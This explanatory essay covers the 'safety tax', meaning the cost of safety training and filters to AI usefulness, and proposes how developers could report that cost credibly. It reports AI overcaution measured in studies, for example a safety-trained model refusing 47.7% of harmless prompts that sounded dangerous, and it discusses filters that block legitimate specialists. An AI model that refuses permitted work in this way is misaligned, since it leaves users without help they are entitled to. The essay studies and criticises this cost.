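More recent studies test whether safety training weakens reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. One set of examples had a short, fixed thought followed by a flat refusal, and the other had long reasoning.

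| Version of the model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on flat refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on examples with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on flat refusals nearly halved the model's reasoning score, leaving it below the 40.8% the model had scored before it learned to reason. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training comes last. But the flat refusals also taught the model to think briefly, which would hurt its maths regardless of what the examples were about.

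*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports a related explanation. Reasoning declined more when the safety examples differed more from the model's own way of writing. Rewriting the flat refusals in the model's style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over training on the originals.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to prevent the loss during training. At each step, their method calculates one adjustment that would make the model safer, *s*, and another that would make it reason better, *r*. If the two conflict, the method removes the part of *s* that works against *r*:

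new safety adjustment = *s* − [min(0, *s* · *r*) / |*r*|²] × *r*.

After this training, a small model's average score on general tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, while its average safety score rose from 44% to 93%. Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax.

In the same paper, however, a model refused 47.7% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 4.7%. This was almost certainly the version that did so well on the general tests, because the safety scores match. Extra training on harmless examples brought the rate down to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate. The general tests didn't reveal the problem because questions about maths and coding rarely sound dangerous.

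Researchers disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes inevitability in its definition of the safety tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), also a survey, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. That conclusion fits these experiments better, because the loss varied so much with the training method. But a measure of usefulness has to include mistaken refusals as well as exam scores.

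### When a lost benchmark point costs a user something

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published a rare comparison of a model with and without a safety measure. It had removed security-related material, but not general coding tasks, from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone could download.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tested the effect of the cuts. The model was given the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the program itself and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

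The 9.5-point fall may be a difference of only two tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives scores on the same test of 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 and 85.7% for a model from DeepSeek. All four scores match what models would get by solving 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks out of 21. If the test has 21 tasks, the margin of error on the fall is about 21 points, so the cuts may have made no difference. A test with 42 tasks would also fit the scores, but a difference of four tasks would still be weak evidence that the cuts had an effect.

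If the fall is real, its cost to a user depends on what that user does:

loss = times the user needs the ability × fall in the success rate × value of each lost success.

A penetration tester who attempts 20 similar exploits a month would succeed about two fewer times, while a novelist who attempts none would lose nothing. The tester would lose less if a fourth attempt worked or if another model could do the job. The cuts are meant to lower attackers' success in the same way, and the test score doesn't distinguish attackers from penetration testers.

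Usage logs wouldn't help much. A model that lacks an ability gives a worse answer instead of refusing, so there are no refusals to count. Moonshot AI also can't observe people who run the downloaded model on their own computers. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general coding. Moonshot would have to compare that score with that of the version trained without the cuts to find out whether they also weakened ordinary programming.

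### How large the tax is, and for whom

Anthropic's weapons filter flagged one query in 2,000, which is the best evidence from a live product that the tax is now small. Sun and colleagues make a similar case for safety training. The main objection is that these are averages. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes, one in which safety causes no loss of performance and one in which it causes a total loss. A single filter can produce both if it blocks every question from a virologist and none from an accountant.

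Constellation Research argued that Fable 5's restrictions may affect specialists most, and Vals AI's benchmark results support that view. But the benchmark doesn't show how often specialists ask similar questions at work, or how much they lose when another model answers. Verified access also helps some specialists.

The tax can also differ between languages. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with versions whose weights had been changed to remove most of their tendency to refuse. An AI judge chose the more helpful answer to harmless prompts that sound sensitive. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in the five other languages tested than in English.

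Qwen3 showed the reverse pattern. The judge preferred the version without safety training in 57.4% of English comparisons, but in only 47.9% on average across four other languages. Yoon and colleagues think the safety training hardly took effect in those languages. A low alignment tax can therefore mean that a safeguard isn't working.

On two of the three sets of prompts, refusals explained little of the loss. The safety-trained models often answered, but with fewer practical steps or less detail, which a developer would miss by counting only refusals.

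Other alignment work clearly makes products better. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Leike calls such a gain a negative tax, but notes that the comparison left out content restrictions, which may make a product less useful. If instruction training makes a product 20% more useful and a filter makes it 2% less useful, customers will still much prefer the new product, and the company may never notice that the filter is too broad.

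Leike's main worry is competition. Customers can easily switch between models offered through an API, so even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had fewer restrictions and became more widely used. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. Users who have a second assistant may also take a blocked question to it without cancelling the first.

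Leike thinks a much larger tax might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to win customers. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

A low average cost also doesn't show that a restriction is worth having, because it doesn't measure the harm prevented. Suppose a filter costs users $5 million a year in total, and an attack it might prevent would do $10 billion of damage. The filter is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of that attack by more than 0.05 percentage points. No A/B test could detect such a change, and if the attack caused a pandemic, it would harm people in both groups.

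Even simpler evidence about harm is scarce. CTC Sentinel (July 2026), a journal about terrorism, reported that there seemed to be no plans to systematically measure how leading models respond to people who ask for help with an attack.

The possibility of catastrophe can't justify every filter, though. If two filters stop the same attacks but one blocks ten times as many chemists, the developer should use the other. Data on how much filters burden users are most useful for choices like this, where the options offer similar protection.

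### Why a developer might want a low figure or a high one

A developer can usually find a suitable figure without lying, whether it wants a low estimate of the burden on users to defend a safeguard or a high one to oppose a rule requiring that safeguard.

Suppose a filter affects 1% of customers in a month and raises their chance of cancelling from 2% to 4%. The company could describe this same result by saying that it loses an extra 0.02% of its customers a month, or that the filter doubles cancellations among the people affected. If those people pay ten times as much as everyone else, the company could also describe it as a loss of about 0.2% of its revenue.

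The choice of which tests to publish also affects how large the fall in usage appears. Suppose a filter reduces usage by 1%, and the company runs five separate tests, each with a standard error of half a percentage point. On average, the mildest of the five results will be a fall of about 0.4% and the most severe a fall of about 1.6%. Publishing only the most severe result could make the fall look about four times as large as publishing only the mildest.

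In two cases, companies published the more flattering figure. Meta publicised the share of teenagers who kept its break reminder on, but not the tiny share who had set one. Anthropic changed its definition of a false positive between two announcements about Fable's filters. Neither choice proves that the company meant to mislead.

Moonshot's result was convenient for the company in two ways. Constantin notes that the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips, so a fall in hacking ability was useful evidence of restraint. The score of 81% also made its model look very capable.

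Restricting access to a model can make its developer's claims harder to check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticized Anthropic for not releasing a model even for independent evaluation. Khlaaf said this served the company's "safety first" image while making it harder for experts to validate its claims. Anthropic may still have had good safety reasons, and a self-serving figure can be correct, but outsiders need some way to check.

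### What a credible report would contain

A developer could remove most of this freedom by publishing the following together:

| What to publish | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The version used for comparison | A filter looks less costly beside an older filter than beside none |
| Every count and its denominator | Requests, sessions and users give very different rates |
| Results by field and language | An average can hide a profession that can hardly use the product |
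| Confidence intervals | "No significant change" may only mean that the test was small |
| Departures from the original group | People who leave disappear from later averages |
| The fallback and the quality of its answers | A slightly weaker answer costs less than an error message |
| A plan registered before the test | The developer could otherwise choose the metric after seeing the results |
| Outside access to the data | Readers otherwise have to trust the company's calculations |
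| How many attacks each version stopped | A cheaper filter may simply be a weaker one |

The registered plan should specify the main metric, the length of the test and the largest acceptable loss, and commit the company to publishing the results, whatever they are. Announcing a test of a weapons filter could alert attackers that some accounts have less protection. The company could instead give the plan to an independent auditor, who would publish it after the test.

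Results by field are harder to produce because companies often don't know what their users do for a living. Companies could sort conversations by topic or ask a random sample of users about their work. Some fields will have too few users for a precise estimate, and the report should show the wide intervals for those fields instead of grouping them under "other".

A company could let outside researchers study its usage data without handing over private conversations. The researchers could send their analysis code to the company, which would run it on its own computers and return only totals. An auditor would still need to check that the company had included all the right users, and could read a random sample of blocked requests under a confidentiality agreement.

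The version without safeguards is the most sensitive item, but some outsiders already test one. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its evaluators tested closed American models with system-level safeguards disabled, in order to compare the models' hacking abilities with Kimi K3's. The same evaluators could run legitimate security tasks with the safeguards on and then off. The difference in results would estimate the loss on those tasks without giving the public an unprotected product.

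Maier suggests that other developers could be asked to publish with-and-without comparisons like Moonshot's. Anyone can test Moonshot's released model, but to check the 9.5-point difference they would also need the tasks, the number of tasks and the version trained without the cuts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation. It also lets approved researchers request certain data from the largest platforms. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for services that carry other people's posts, so the rules may not cover a chatbot that refuses to answer a question. A similar rule for AI products would have to define an error carefully, or developers could lower their reported error rates by counting every deliberate block as correct.
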